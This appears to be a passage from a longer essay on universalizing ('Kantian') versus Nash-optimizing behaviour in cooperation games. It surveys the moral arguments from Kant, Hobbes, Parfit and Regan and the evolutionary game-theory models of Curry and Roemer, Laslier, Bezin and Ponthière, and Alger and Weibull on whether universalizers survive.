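Real people sometimes do the opposite and become more generous. Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors*, studied people who contributed in every round of a repeated game, whatever the others did. Earlier experiments with pairs had found that people took advantage of a partner who always cooperated. But Weber and Murnighan found that in groups of four, the other members contributed more when a consistent contributor was present. In one set of six-round games, the consistent contributors earned $7.45 on average, which was less than their groupmates' $8.08 but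 more than the $5.93 earned by members of groups without a consistent contributor.

Generous groupmates may have made it easier to keep contributing, rather than the reverse, so Weber and Murnighan planted a consistent contributor in some groups. In one experiment, the planted person earned 2,633 units when introduced as a PhD student and 2,312 when introduced as a part-time secretary, while members of groups without a consistent contributor earned 1,806. This comparison overstates the advantage of consistent contributors because it excludes five of the nine groups without a planted contributor. In those five, somebody contributed in every round unprompted, and the groups were more cooperative. In another experiment, where the researchers excluded only one such group, the planted contributor did about as well as members of the ordinary groups, which is still better than being exploited.

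These games also favored contributors. One other contributor was enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the games went on long enough for people to respond to what they saw. A Nash optimizer playing a single round would have no reason to respond.

Whether universalizers gain depends on their number in some games and on their share of the population in others. In the ten-player fund their share matters, so if a hundred players divided the tripled fund, 34 would have to contribute before the contributors gained. Schelling contrasts two problems that whalers might face. If they want a lighthouse, they need only enough contributors to keep the cost to each one low, however many other ships use the light. If they want to conserve whales, the result depends on how many others hunt without limit. When enough others do, restrained whalers cannot gain by their restraint, however many of them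 there are.

*A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (2019) models the use of a shared resource over time. In the model, a large enough fraction of universalizers substantially reduces overuse, even though nobody punishes the rest. But free-riders benefit from a healthier resource too, so reducing overuse doesn't guarantee that the universalizers come out ahead.

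The payoffs determine how much a lone contributor loses and how many contributors are needed for each to gain. If the organizer of the ten-player fund doubled the contributions instead of tripling them, a lone contributor would lose 0.8 instead of 0.7, and it would take six contributors instead of four for each to gain. If the organizer multiplied them by five, a lone contributor would lose 0.5, and three contributors would be enough. Other changes affect only the free-rider. Raising the lone defector's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from 5 to 6 widens the gap between the players, but the universalizer still gets 1 point less than under joint defection.

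In other games, one unrestrained player can eliminate everyone's gains, including its own. Hofstadter ran a lottery in the same 1983 column, with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing a number on a postcard. More than 2,000 people wrote in, and 1,133 of them asked for a single entry. If everyone had done so, the prize would have been a little under $500. But fourteen people asked for a googolplex of entries, a number too long to write out in full, and any one of those postcards was enough to reduce the prize to practically nothing. The fourteen gained nothing, and the people who had asked for one entry lost their chance of the $500.

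## Whether one must cooperate when others do not

A lone contributor to the ten-player fund loses 0.7, but it may still have a duty to contribute. Telling the truth and keeping promises can also leave a person worse off, and few people think that this alone cancels the duty. The moral question is whether other people's refusal to cooperate changes what one ought to do. A government faces this question when it considers cutting greenhouse gas emissions while other governments do nothing, and so does a taxpayer whose neighbors evade their taxes.

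The question matters to someone who thinks it is wrong to do what they wouldn't want everyone to do. Someone who universalizes only for their own benefit can stop when others don't cooperate.

### A duty that others breach

The argument for cooperating regardless runs as follows:

1. One ought to do what one would want everyone to do.
2. In a prisoner's dilemma, one would want everyone to cooperate.
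3. One's duty does not lapse because other people breach theirs.
4. Therefore one ought to cooperate, even with a defector.

The classic support for line 3 comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which describes a "realm of ends", a community whose members live by laws that each of them could lay down for all. Such a community would exist if everybody followed those laws. Kant grants that a person who follows them can't count on others to do the same, or on nature to reward them with happiness. But the law "still remains in full force, because it commands categorically". A categorical command applies whatever one wants, so it still applies when the results are disappointing.

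This is convincing for many duties. Other people's lies and murders don't permit one to lie or murder. But some duties depend on what the other party does. A buyer, for example, owes the price only if the seller delivers the goods. Perhaps the duty to cooperate is also conditional, and one owes cooperation only to those who cooperate. If everyone followed that conditional policy, and knew that everyone did, they would all cooperate, just as they would under an unconditional policy. Someone who asks only what they would want everyone to do therefore has no reason to prefer the unconditional policy.

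A categorical law can bind everyone at all times and still require different acts depending on how others behave. The duty to pay for delivered goods, for example, is categorical in Kant's sense because it binds buyers who would rather keep their money, but it requires payment only if the goods are delivered. Calling the duty to cooperate categorical therefore doesn't settle whether one must cooperate when others do not.

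### A rule that needs general compliance

The argument on the other side starts from the purpose of cooperating:

1. The duty to cooperate exists because everyone benefits when people generally cooperate.
2. When others defect, one's own cooperation doesn't bring about that benefit.
3. A rule gives no reason to obey it where obedience doesn't serve the rule's purpose.
4. Therefore one has no duty to cooperate with defectors.

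In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes sets out "laws of nature" that require people to seek peace, keep their agreements and treat one another as equals. The laws are meant to keep people alive, but someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others, and procure his own certain ruin". Hobbes concludes that people must always want the laws to take effect and make a sincere effort toward that, but don't always have to act on them. For Hobbes, anyone who has sufficient security that others will keep the laws, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

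Hobbes's excuse is narrower than the general argument, because it applies only when cooperating would ruin someone, and a loss of 0.7 is not ruin. In the preceding chapter he says more broadly that nobody has a reason to give up their claim to take whatever they like if others won't give up theirs, but he again argues this on the ground that anyone who did so would become prey.

The weakest part of the general argument is its claim that lone cooperation doesn't bring the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point by doing so and gives the defector 4 more. A lone contributor to the fund gives the other nine a total of 2.7. These benefits are real but not mutual, so the argument succeeds if the duty to cooperate rests on mutual advantage, but not if it rests on the good of everyone counted equally.

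The duty might also rest on fairness. A free-rider treats contributors unfairly by benefiting from what they contribute while giving nothing. If nobody else contributes, a person who keeps their unit takes advantage of nobody, so fairness is no reason to contribute. If four out of ten contribute, the other six benefit from those contributions and so treat the four unfairly. On this view, a few defectors don't release anyone from the duty, though it would lapse if everyone else defected.

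Excusing everyone until the others cooperate could also leave willing people waiting for one another forever. Hobbes partly answers this worry by requiring people to keep trying to create the security that would let them all start.

### Kant on property

Kant himself makes one kind of restraint conditional on other people's restraint. In his *Science of Right* (1797), also translated as the *Doctrine of Right*, he asks how somebody can own something they aren't holding. A person who claims a field as their own claims to impose a new duty on everyone else to keep off it. Kant argues that one person's will can't bind everyone, and that the claimant must at least accept the same duty toward others. He concludes that nobody is obliged to leave other people's possessions alone unless those people guarantee to do the same. Nor does anyone have to wait for a robbery before demanding the guarantee,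 because each person can find in themselves the inclination to dominate others. Kant holds that only a common authority with the power to enforce its laws can give everybody this assurance.

This is compatible with the *Groundwork*, where the unreliability of others was no excuse, because the *Groundwork* concerns the maxims on which a person acts, which are up to that person whatever anyone else does. The passages on property concern claims that people may enforce against one another. Without the guarantee, the duty to keep off the field never fully came into force, like the duty to pay for goods that never arrived, so others' breaches did not end it.

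Kant recognizes a provisional kind of ownership before there is a state. Someone who occupies a field may rightfully resist anyone who disturbs them and refuses to join a common legal order. If people recognized no possessions at that stage, he argues, they would have no duties about possessions, and so no obligation to set up a state. Other duties hold even without a guarantee that others will comply. For example, wrenching an apple out of someone's hand wrongs that person directly, because it interferes with their freedom and not just with a thing they left somewhere.

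The duty to leave the lawless condition also holds without a guarantee that others will cooperate. Kant writes that people who intend to stay in that condition do one another no injustice even when they fight, yet are in the highest degree wrong for wanting to stay where nobody is secure. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, stress that Kant treats the need for a civil legal order as a postulate, a starting point for reasoning about right. So people have an unconditional duty to help create the guarantee, and they owe one another full restraint about possessions once it exists. Hobbes arrives at much the same structure, but his reason is self-preservation, while Kant's is that one private will has no authority over another.

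### Kant's tests in the prisoner's dilemma

The economist Mark White argues in *Kantian Ethics and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (2009) that Kant does not require cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even between two people of good will. If he is right, this undercuts the first line of the argument for unconditional cooperation, at least as a reading of Kant. White goes through the tests one by one in a later chapter, *Kantian Ethics, Economics, and Decision-Making* (2011).

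Kant's stricter universal-law test rules out maxims that one can't conceive of everyone acting on. Defection passes, since both players can defect at once. The other test rules out maxims that one couldn't rationally will everyone to act on. Joint defection leaves both players with less than joint cooperation would, but White sees nothing irrational in willing it unless it threatens serious harm. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that neither prisoner would like defection to become a universal practice. White replies that Sen confuses willing with liking. The same distinction separates Kant from the theory of Kantian equilibrium, which is about what agents would like.

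Cooperation helps the other player, and White readily describes it as kind or even noble. But Kant calls the duty to help others an imperfect duty. It requires people to care about others' welfare without prescribing any particular sacrifice.

Kant's formula of humanity forbids using people merely as means. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2002) explains that this partly means never treating them in ways to which they could not consent. White thinks the main ways of doing that are coercion and deception, and the game includes neither. He compares a defector to a firm that cuts its prices and takes business from a rival. The duty to cooperate becomes strict only if the players have promised to cooperate, and nothing obliges them to promise. Each could promise on condition that the other does too, but that would reassure only a player who knew the other was a Kantian.

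White's treatment of the stricter test is open to question, because the result depends on how one understands the test and describes the maxim. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, reads it as a practical test, which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone took it. Suppose a player defects to get 5 points. That works only if the other player cooperates. If everyone defected, the player would get 1, so the maxim fails. A player who defects to avoid getting 0 would still avoid it if everyone defected, so that maxim passes. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant's ethics forbids taking advantage of cooperators but permits protecting oneself against defectors. This result is more plausible than a general permission to defect, and it fits a mixed population better than a general ban.

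### Dealing with wrongdoers

Korsgaard addresses the complaint that Kant's ideals leave people powerless in the face of evil. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argues that the universal-law test permits this lie. The murderer assumes that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer, so the lie would deceive him even if everyone lied to murderers. The formula of humanity, however, forbids every lie, because nobody can consent to being deceived. She concludes that this formula describes how people should treat one another under ideal conditions, and that morality also needs "special principles for dealing with evil".

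In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, Pruss summarizes the proposal as a two-level theory in which the universal-law test always applies, while the more demanding ideals can give way when one is dealing with other people's evil. He rejects the basis for the proposal, arguing that the universal-law test also forbids the lie.

Defecting against a known defector seems easier to justify than lying to a murderer, since someone who defects openly deceives nobody. In a group, however, defection also harms people who cooperate. Suppose four people contribute to the ten-player fund and one of them stops in protest at the six free-riders. Each free-rider's gain drops from 1.2 to 0.9, and each of the three remaining contributors goes from a gain of 0.2 to a loss of 0.1. The drop is 0.3 per person in both groups, but it leaves the remaining contributors worse off than if nobody had contributed.

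### The ideal world

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit discusses what he calls the ideal-world objection. The objection is that a person who does what would be best if everyone did it is acting as though everyone will, and the results may be terrible if others do not. For example, a country might disarm because universal disarmament would be best, and its neighbors might then invade.

One could add an exception to the rule, but universalizing doesn't determine which one. Compare "never fight, except to defend yourself if someone attacks" with "never fight, but if someone attacks, kill as many people as you can". If everyone followed either rule, nobody would fight, so the exception would never apply. The two rules therefore look equally good to someone who considers only that world. The policy of cooperating with cooperators has the same problem. Universalizing doesn't count against it,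 but doesn't favor it over harsher or milder policies toward defectors.

Parfit (2017) writes in *Responses* that many Kantians have regretfully given up on Kant's formula, but that two revisions would make it work. In one revised version, the right principles are those whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. This version still starts from universal acceptance, so we have to consider separately what a principle does among people who reject it.

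Another approach is to demand good results at every level of compliance. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people who can each push a button or not. The total good is 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. A person who does what would be best if everyone did it will push, and produces 0 if the other person doesn't. A person who instead does whatever is best given the other's action avoids that failure. But two such people may both not push, because either of them would reduce the total from 6 to 0 by switching alone.

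Regan calls a moral theory "adaptable" if those who follow it, however many they are, are sure to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) reports his proof that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells agents which outward actions to take. Regan instead proposes that agents cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. Followers of this principle first identify who else is willing to follow it, then take everyone else's behavior as given and carry out the best joint plan. Two followers will both push the button, but a follower paired with someone who won't push will not push either.

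The principle doesn't protect its followers from exploitation, because it judges results by how good they are for everyone, defectors included. A lone follower in the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate with a defector, since that raises their joint payoff. Regan expects people to make useful sacrifices even when others sacrifice less, though not sacrifices that do no good.

### A country that cuts emissions alone

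If the argument for unconditional cooperation is right, a country must cut its emissions by as much as it would want every country in its position to cut. Regan would first ask what the cuts achieve. If other countries' emissions stay the same, each tonne the country cuts helps everyone, as each unit contributed does in the contribution game. If its lower demand makes fuel cheaper, other countries may burn more and cancel part of the benefit, as the free-riders did on the lake. A follower of Regan would compare the cuts with other plans, such as developing cheap clean technology with willing countries, and choose whichever does the most good given what the unwilling countries do.

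Hobbes's excuse covers only cuts that would expose a country to ruin, and even then the country must sincerely try to reach an agreement. Kant's account of property fits fairly well here, since he counts states among those who can't be secure from one another without a common law. If other countries recognize no limit on their use of the atmosphere, a country may have no duty to keep to the share they would assign it, but it still has a duty to work toward a binding agreement. Their failure to recognize a limit would not excuse emissions that injure people, because Kant doesn't make respect for people's bodies depend on a guarantee that others will do the same. White also makes an exception for serious harm, so even his permissive reading of Kant may require some cuts.

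### A taxpayer among evaders

The taxpayer lives under laws and courts, and so has much of the assurance that countries lack. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) quotes a lecture in which Kant tells people to stop seeking right by their own judgment and leave it to the legislator and the judge. A taxpayer who withholds payment because the neighbors evade has gone back to private judgment. Hobbes would also require payment as long as the state punishes enough evaders to provide security. If it punishes hardly any, the taxpayer loses that security, but paying an ordinary tax bill still doesn't ruin anyone.

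Tax evasion usually involves filing a false return, which makes it worse than defecting in a game. White's defense of defection relies on the absence of deception, so it doesn't extend to the evader. Korsgaard's argument about lying to deceivers doesn't cover the evader either, because the false return deceives the tax office, not the dishonest neighbors. This objection doesn't apply to a taxpayer who openly refuses to pay, though that taxpayer still has a legal duty to do so.

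For Regan, whether to pay a tax depends largely on what the money would achieve. A school can use one honest person's taxes even if most people pay nothing. But suppose the tax is for a bridge that takes five people's payments to build, only one person is willing to pay, and the money will be wasted if the bridge isn't built. Under Regan's principle, that person should put the money to better use unless they can find four others who will pay. Someone who accepts the argument for unconditional cooperation would have to pay even though the bridge won't be built.

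## Whether universalizers survive in a mixed population

Someone who cooperates out of duty may be willing to end up worse off. But if people tend to copy those who are doing well, a rule that makes its followers worse off may lose followers over time. Evolutionary game theory studies this process with models that treat universalizers and Nash optimizers as two types and calculate how each type's share of the population changes.

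### How types grow and shrink

The standard model is the replicator equation, which a review titled *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) credits to Taylor and Jonker. Members of a very large population meet in random pairs to play a game. A type's share grows if the type earns more than the population average, and shrinks if it earns less. With two types, let k be the share of universalizers, U their average payoff and N the average payoff of Nash optimizers. Then k changes at the rate

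k(1 − k)(U − N).

The type that earns more grows as a share of the population. The shares change slowly when either type is rare, because a type spreads through its existing members. The equation models selection but not mutation, as Lacombe (2023) notes in *Kantian evolutionary game theory*, so a type that has died out never returns.

A type is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone belongs to it, it does better than any rare newcomer. Since a rare newcomer mostly meets the common type, we first compare how the two do against the common type. If they tie, we compare how they do against the newcomer. According to *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (2016), a population that starts close enough to an evolutionarily stable state returns to it under the replicator equation. Stability doesn't explain how a population got there.

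Universalizers who cooperate with everyone fail this test in the original prisoner's dilemma, the contribution game and the fishing game, and Nash optimizers pass it. In all three games, a Nash optimizer earns more than a universalizer would in its place, whichever type it meets. Unconditional universalizers therefore dwindle whatever their starting share, although a population of only them would be better off than the Nash optimizers who replace them.

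### When types are visible

Most economists who study the evolution of behavior let preferences evolve and assume that everyone is a Nash optimizer. In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, Curry and Roemer (2012) instead assume that all agents are selfish and let the way they optimize evolve.

In Curry and Roemer's first case, agents can see each other's type. They assume that a universalizer who recognizes a Nash optimizer plays a best response, because there is no point in universalizing with someone who won't. With the original payoffs, two universalizers then earn 3 each, while both agents in any other pair defect and earn 1 each. Nash optimizers therefore always earn 1, while universalizers earn 1 + 2k on average, where k is their share of the population. Universalizers earn more whenever k is above zero, so they drive the Nash optimizers to extinction.

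Universalizers spread slowly at first because, while rare, they seldom meet one another. Under the replicator equation, they take about 18 times as long to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the population as from 50 to 99 per cent.

The winners here universalize only with their own kind and behave exactly like Nash optimizers with everyone else. This gives Nash optimizers a reason to pass for universalizers, and Curry and Roemer expect that some would learn to in the long run.

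### When types are hidden

In the second case, agents know how common each type is but not which type they have met. Curry and Roemer give each player a payoff of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone cooperator gets a < 0, and a lone defector gets b > 1.

A universalizer in this model relies on prediction, expecting other universalizers to match its choice. If n is the share of Nash optimizers, it expects (1 − n) + na from cooperating and 0 from defecting. When a + b is at most 1, it therefore cooperates as long as

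n ≤ 1/(1 − a).

Suppose a lone cooperator gets −0.5 and a lone defector gets 1.2. Universalizers then cooperate as long as Nash optimizers make up less than two thirds of the population. If 25 per cent are Nash optimizers, a universalizer earns 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 on average, while a Nash optimizer earns 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

| Share of Nash optimizers | Universalizers do this | Universalizer earns | Nash optimizer earns |
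|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0% | cooperate | 1 | 1.2 |
| 25% | cooperate | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| 50% | cooperate | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 80% | defect | 0 | 0 |

The Nash optimizer scores higher than a universalizer wherever universalizers cooperate. Against a universalizer it gets 1.2 where a universalizer would get 1, and against another Nash optimizer it gets 0 where a universalizer would get −0.5. It therefore does better in any mixture of the two, and the Nash optimizers' share of the population keeps growing.

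Curry and Roemer conclude that Nash optimizers drive universalizers to extinction, unless the universalizers already behave just like them. That exception applies in this example. Once Nash optimizers pass two thirds of the population, the universalizers stop cooperating, everyone earns 0, and selection no longer favors either type. Universalizers could therefore persist indefinitely at up to a third of the population, behaving just like Nash optimizers. If chance raised their share above a third, they would start cooperating again, and their share would fall until they stopped.

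With other payoffs, universalizers stop cooperating gradually as the share of Nash optimizers grows. If a lone defector gets 2 instead of 1.2, universalizers always cooperate until Nash optimizers make up half the population. They cooperate with probability ¾ when that share reaches 60 per cent, and stop at 75 per cent. They still earn less than Nash optimizers as long as they cooperate at all.

Curry and Roemer find the same pattern in a second game, the random dictator game. Two players toss a coin, and the winner decides how to divide a sum of money between them. A Nash optimizer who wins keeps all of it, while a universalizer keeps the share it would want either player to keep after winning. That share is half, because Curry and Roemer's players dislike risk and prefer a certain half to an even chance of everything or nothing.

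Suppose a player values money at the square root of the amount, with the whole sum counting as 1. Two universalizers who share equally each get a value of √½, or about 0.71, while a Nash optimizer playing another Nash optimizer expects 0.5. If types are visible, universalizers take over, as before. If types are hidden and 25 per cent of the players are Nash optimizers, a universalizer keeps 0.64 of the money and gives away the rest. Its expected value is then 0.625, compared with 0.725 for a Nash optimizer.

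In this game, hidden universalizers decline toward extinction because they never completely stop giving. The decline is very slow toward the end, though, because giving then costs them almost nothing. When only a tenth of the population universalizes, a universalizer gives away just 1 per cent of the money.

### The stag hunt

In both of these games, a Nash optimizer does best by exploiting a generous partner. In a coordination game such as the stag hunt, it does best by cooperating with a partner who cooperates, so universalizers might be expected to do better. Roemer claimed that "in games of pure coordination, Kantians drive Nashers to extinction". Laslier (2020) replies in *Do Kantians drive others to extinction?* that this doesn't always happen.

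Lacombe sets out Laslier's model with these payoffs, one's own first:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **Hunt hares** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Let y be the share of the whole population that hunts stags. Hunting stags then yields 2y − 1 on average, and hunting hares yields y/2. Hunting stags yields more if y is above two thirds.

Universalizers always hunt stags, and Roemer assumed that Nash optimizers always hunt hares. Even under that assumption, universalizers take over only if they start with more than two thirds of the population. Laslier objects that an agent looking for its best response would stop hunting hares once stags gave a higher payoff. In his model, Nash optimizers gradually switch to whichever prey has the higher payoff, while agents also switch between the two types according to each type's payoff. Both changes follow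 a replicator equation.

The outcome depends on the population's starting mix. Suppose half the agents are universalizers, who all hunt stags, and half of the Nash optimizers also hunt stags, so that 75 per cent of the population hunts stags. Hunting stags then yields more than hunting hares, and the remaining hare hunters gradually switch. The universalizers' share of the population grows while some Nash optimizers still hunt hares, but they lose their advantage once everyone hunts stags, so both types survive.

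If only a quarter of the Nash optimizers hunt stags at the start, stag hunters make up 62.5 per cent of the population, just short of two thirds, so hunting hares yields more. The Nash optimizers switch to hares, and the universalizers keep hunting stags with fewer and fewer partners until they die out.

The share of universalizers in the good outcome depends on how quickly Nash optimizers learn. Laslier expects agents to change prey faster than they change type. In the example that starts with 75 per cent hunting stags, universalizers grow from 50 to only 53 per cent of the population if prey changes five times as fast as type, but to 97 per cent if type changes five times as fast as prey. The dividing line between the good and bad outcomes is the same in both cases.

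This is a fair correction to Roemer, but it isn't bad news for cooperation, because the Nash optimizers who survive in the good outcome do so by having learned to hunt stags. The bad outcome is more troubling. A small group of universalizers can't get stag hunting started in a population of hare hunters, even though everyone would be better off if they all hunted stags.

### Rules passed on through upbringing

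In all these models, types spread because they earn more. But parents also try to pass on their values, and may not choose the values that earn the most. *The Tragedy of the Commons and Socialization* (Bezin and Ponthière, 2019) models herders who decide how many sheep to graze on a common pasture. Each sheep produces less as the total number of sheep grows, so Nash optimizers overuse the pasture as they did the lake.

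In their 2016 working paper of the same title, Bezin and Ponthière distinguish two kinds of universalizer. A pure Kantian is a herder who keeps as many sheep as they would want every herder to keep. An impure Kantian keeps as many as they would want every Kantian to keep, taking the Nash optimizers' herds as given. Pure Kantians keep the same number whoever their neighbors are, while impure Kantians behave almost like Nash optimizers when they are rare and exactly like pure Kantians when everyone universalizes.

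Each herder has one child and makes some effort to pass on its rule. If the effort fails, the child copies a random adult. Parents want their children to do well, but judge this by their own rule. A pure Kantian parent asks what would happen if everyone kept a herd the size of the child's, while a Nash parent asks what the child would earn given the herds that others keep. Both therefore prefer a child who shares their rule.

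The universalizers' share then changes from one generation to the next by

k(1 − k)(effort of universalizing parents − effort of Nash parents).

This has the same form as the replicator equation, but with parental effort in place of earnings. Parents of a rare type have to put in more effort than parents of a common type, whose child will probably pick up their rule from other adults anyway. Neither type dies out, whether the universalizers are pure or impure and whether or not types are visible.

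In Bezin and Ponthière's numerical example, universalizers survive even though Nash optimizers earn about twice as much. If a pure Kantian keeps 100 sheep, a Nash optimizer keeps about 396, and the population settles at 73 per cent universalizers. Under the ordinary replicator equation, Nash optimizers would take over. Universalizers earn slightly more than they would if everyone were a Nash optimizer, so they suffer a relative loss but are not exploited.

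### How a quota can backfire

A government might limit each herd to protect the pasture. In the example, suppose it sets a quota of 360 sheep, which binds only the Nash optimizers. At first this works, and the average herd falls from 179 sheep to 169. But the quota also changes what parents want for their children:

- Universalizing parents worry less about having a Nash child, because the child can no longer keep such an excessive herd. They put less effort into passing on their rule.
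- Nash parents see that each sheep produces more now that the pasture is less crowded. That helps whoever keeps the most sheep, so they put more effort into raising Nash children. The quota does stop those children from keeping the herd they would like, but they lose little by this if the quota is weak.

The share of universalizers falls from 73 to about 69 per cent, and the average herd rises back to 179.5, slightly more than before the quota. Bezin and Ponthière report that in this example any quota that cuts the Nash optimizers' herds by less than 13 per cent ends up increasing the total number of sheep. A strict enough quota still reduces the total. With impure Kantians, weak quotas can also increase it.

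A tax on sheep does better in their simulations. It also leaves the pasture less crowded, but it costs those with the largest herds the most, which makes the Nash rule less attractive to pass on. The share of universalizers rises with the tax. But a tax that produced a majority of universalizers might then be repealed, because universalizers already keep the herd they think best and would vote against the tax, while Nash optimizers would vote for it to restrain one another.

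The quota result is a warning about what could happen, but the example gives little reason to expect it soon. The final increase is only about 0.3 per cent. With the cost of upbringing that Bezin and Ponthière use, parents make so little effort that the population needs several hundred generations to get halfway to its new mixture. A lower cost would speed this up without changing the final shares, but the pasture would still benefit from the quota in the meantime.

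Bezin and Ponthière cite a field experiment by Cardenas and colleagues in three Colombian villages, where people decided how much time to spend gathering firewood, which harmed the local water supply. When the experimenters imposed a modest quota, people first cut back almost to the level that was best for the group, then drifted toward selfish choices. This shows that a weak rule can crowd out restraint, but it doesn't support the upbringing explanation, because the same people changed their behavior within a few rounds. Bezin and Ponthière agree that the mechanism was probably different.

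### Types that somebody designs

Someone can also choose an agent's type, as when a programmer writes the rule a program will follow. Curry and Roemer leave open whether types are inborn or chosen, since they think selection works much the same way in both cases. That is reasonable if people keep replacing the agents that earn less with copies of those that earn more. The replicator equation then describes their choices fairly well, and it predicts that in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden types they will end up with agents that defect.

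Selection depends on how the types' earnings compare with each other, but a designer may instead compare what its own agents would earn under different rules. In the hidden-type example where 25 per cent are Nash optimizers, someone designing a single agent should make it a Nash optimizer, because it would earn 0.9 instead of 0.625. Someone designing all of the other 75 per cent should make them universalizers. They would earn less than the Nash optimizers around them, but if they were Nash optimizers too, everyone would earn 0.

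Between these extremes, the best choice depends on how many agents the designer controls. If the rest of the 75 per cent keep cooperating, a designer with more than about 23 per cent of the whole population earns more by having its agents universalize, because they meet one another so often that their defections would mostly hurt each other. If the designer's share is smaller, the defections would mostly hurt agents it doesn't control.

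Designers can also do things that the models exclude. The test for evolutionary stability considers only rare newcomers, but a designer might release many agents at once. In the stag hunt, that could push a population of hare hunters past the two-thirds threshold, which a few universalizers could not do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large release would not save unconditional universalizers if selection continued afterward, because their share shrinks whatever its starting size. A designer could also change every copy of an agent at the same time, or keep running a type with low payoffs for some other reason.

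The models compare only the rules their makers included, and small changes to a rule can matter. Sloev and Lianos, who treat an agent's type as something to choose, find that universalizers in the same contribution game can be evolutionarily stable under one formulation of the scaling test but not under another. So if Nash optimizers drive out one kind of universalizer in a model, they wouldn't necessarily drive out every possible kind.

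## Giving universalization only partial weight

An agent can also universalize in part. It then cares both about the payoff it will really get and about the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, give such an agent the utility function

(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x),

where x is its own action, y is the other player's action and π is the payoff. The weight κ, from 0 to 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is a Nash optimizer, and one with κ = 1 is a full universalizer that ignores y. Alger and Weibull call the whole family *homo moralis*.

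In the contribution game, this utility is highest at a contribution of 1 + κ, whatever the partner gives.

| κ | Gives | Earns with a Nash optimizer | Earns with its own type | Nash optimizer earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ¼ | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Compared with what each of two Nash optimizers earns when they meet, the agent loses κ²/2 when it meets a Nash optimizer and gains κ − κ²/2 when it meets its own type. Halving the weight κ from 1 to ½ cuts the loss to a quarter but keeps three quarters of the gain, because contributing slightly more than 1 barely lowers the giver's own payoff, while the partner gets the full benefit of the increase.

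An agent with a smaller weight also needs fewer partners of its own type. It earns more on average than under all-Nash play if more than κ/2 of the agents it meets are like it. This threshold is half for a full universalizer and a quarter for an agent with κ = ½.

The improvement is smaller on the two-player lake. When an agent with κ = ½ and a Nash optimizer know each other's types, they settle on catches of about 3.27 and 4.36, respectively. The κ = ½ agent earns 14.3, compared with 13.5 for a full universalizer and 16 under all-Nash play.

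In the prisoner's dilemma, partial weight may not reduce the loss at all. Suppose an agent with κ = ½ knows that it faces a defector. Cooperating would earn it 0, or 3 if the other agent did the same, so it averages the two and scores cooperation at 1.5. Defecting scores only 1, because it earns 1 in both cases. The agent therefore cooperates and gets 0, just as a full universalizer would. It cooperates less with its own type, with probability ⅔, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. By Alger and Weibull's formula, agents of the same type always defect against one another if κ is at most ¼, and always cooperate if it is at least ⅔.

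### Larger groups

With more than two players, an agent could imagine everyone else following its example, or only some. Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Evolution and Kantian morality*, allow for both. Their agent puts a separate weight on the payoff it would get for each number of others who might switch to its action, from none to all. In the simplest version, the agent imagines each of the others switching independently with probability κ and maximizes its expected payoff.

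In the ten-player fund, each unit paid in returns 0.3 to every player, so an agent loses 0.7 on each unit it contributes. The agent imagines that each of the other nine players matches its contribution with probability κ, which would return it another 2.7κ per unit on average. It therefore contributes if 2.7κ is more than 0.7, or when κ is above about 0.26. Players in this game contribute everything or nothing, so a lone agent with κ = 0.3 loses the same 0.7 per unit as a full universalizer.

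How an agent distributes weight across scenarios can matter as much as the size of the weights. In Bob Wolf's game, twenty people get $1,000 each if nobody pushes a button. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing. Suppose the other nineteen are about to push. An agent that puts a weight of ½ on all of them holding back and ½ on all of them pushing values holding back at $500, so it holds back. An agent that imagines each of the nineteen holding back independently with probability ½ values holding back at about a fifth of a cent, so it pushes.

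### The weight that selection favors

So far κ could take any value. Alger and Weibull's main result is that natural selection favors a particular value of κ, which depends on who meets whom.

Suppose nearly everyone gives y in the contribution game, and a rare type appears that gives x. If agents meet at random, members of the rare type almost never meet one another. But people often get both their values and their company from their family, neighborhood or school. Assortativity, written σ, is the probability that an agent meets its own type minus the probability that an agent of another type meets that type. When a type is very rare, other types almost never meet it, so σ is the probability that one of its members meets another.

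A member of the rare type then meets its own type with probability σ and a giver of y otherwise. Its average payoff is

x + σx + (1 − σ)y − x²/2,

which is highest at x = 1 + σ, whatever y is. If the common type gives any other amount, a rare type that gives 1 + σ earns more and can spread. If the common type already gives 1 + σ, every rare type that gives a different amount earns less. An agent with degree of morality κ gives 1 + κ, so the stable weight is

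κ = σ.

If σ does not depend on the types' shares, then of any two types, the one that gives an amount closer to 1 + σ earns more, however common it is. Among siblings, for example, σ is ½ if each child is equally likely to take after either parent. A child with a rare preference almost always has only one parent with it, so a sibling shares the preference half the time. In this case 1 + σ is 1.5. Full universalizers give 2 and Nash optimizers give 1, which are equally far from 1.5, so the two types earn the same average payoff in any mixture. An agent with κ = ½ gives 1.5 and earns 0.125 more than either.

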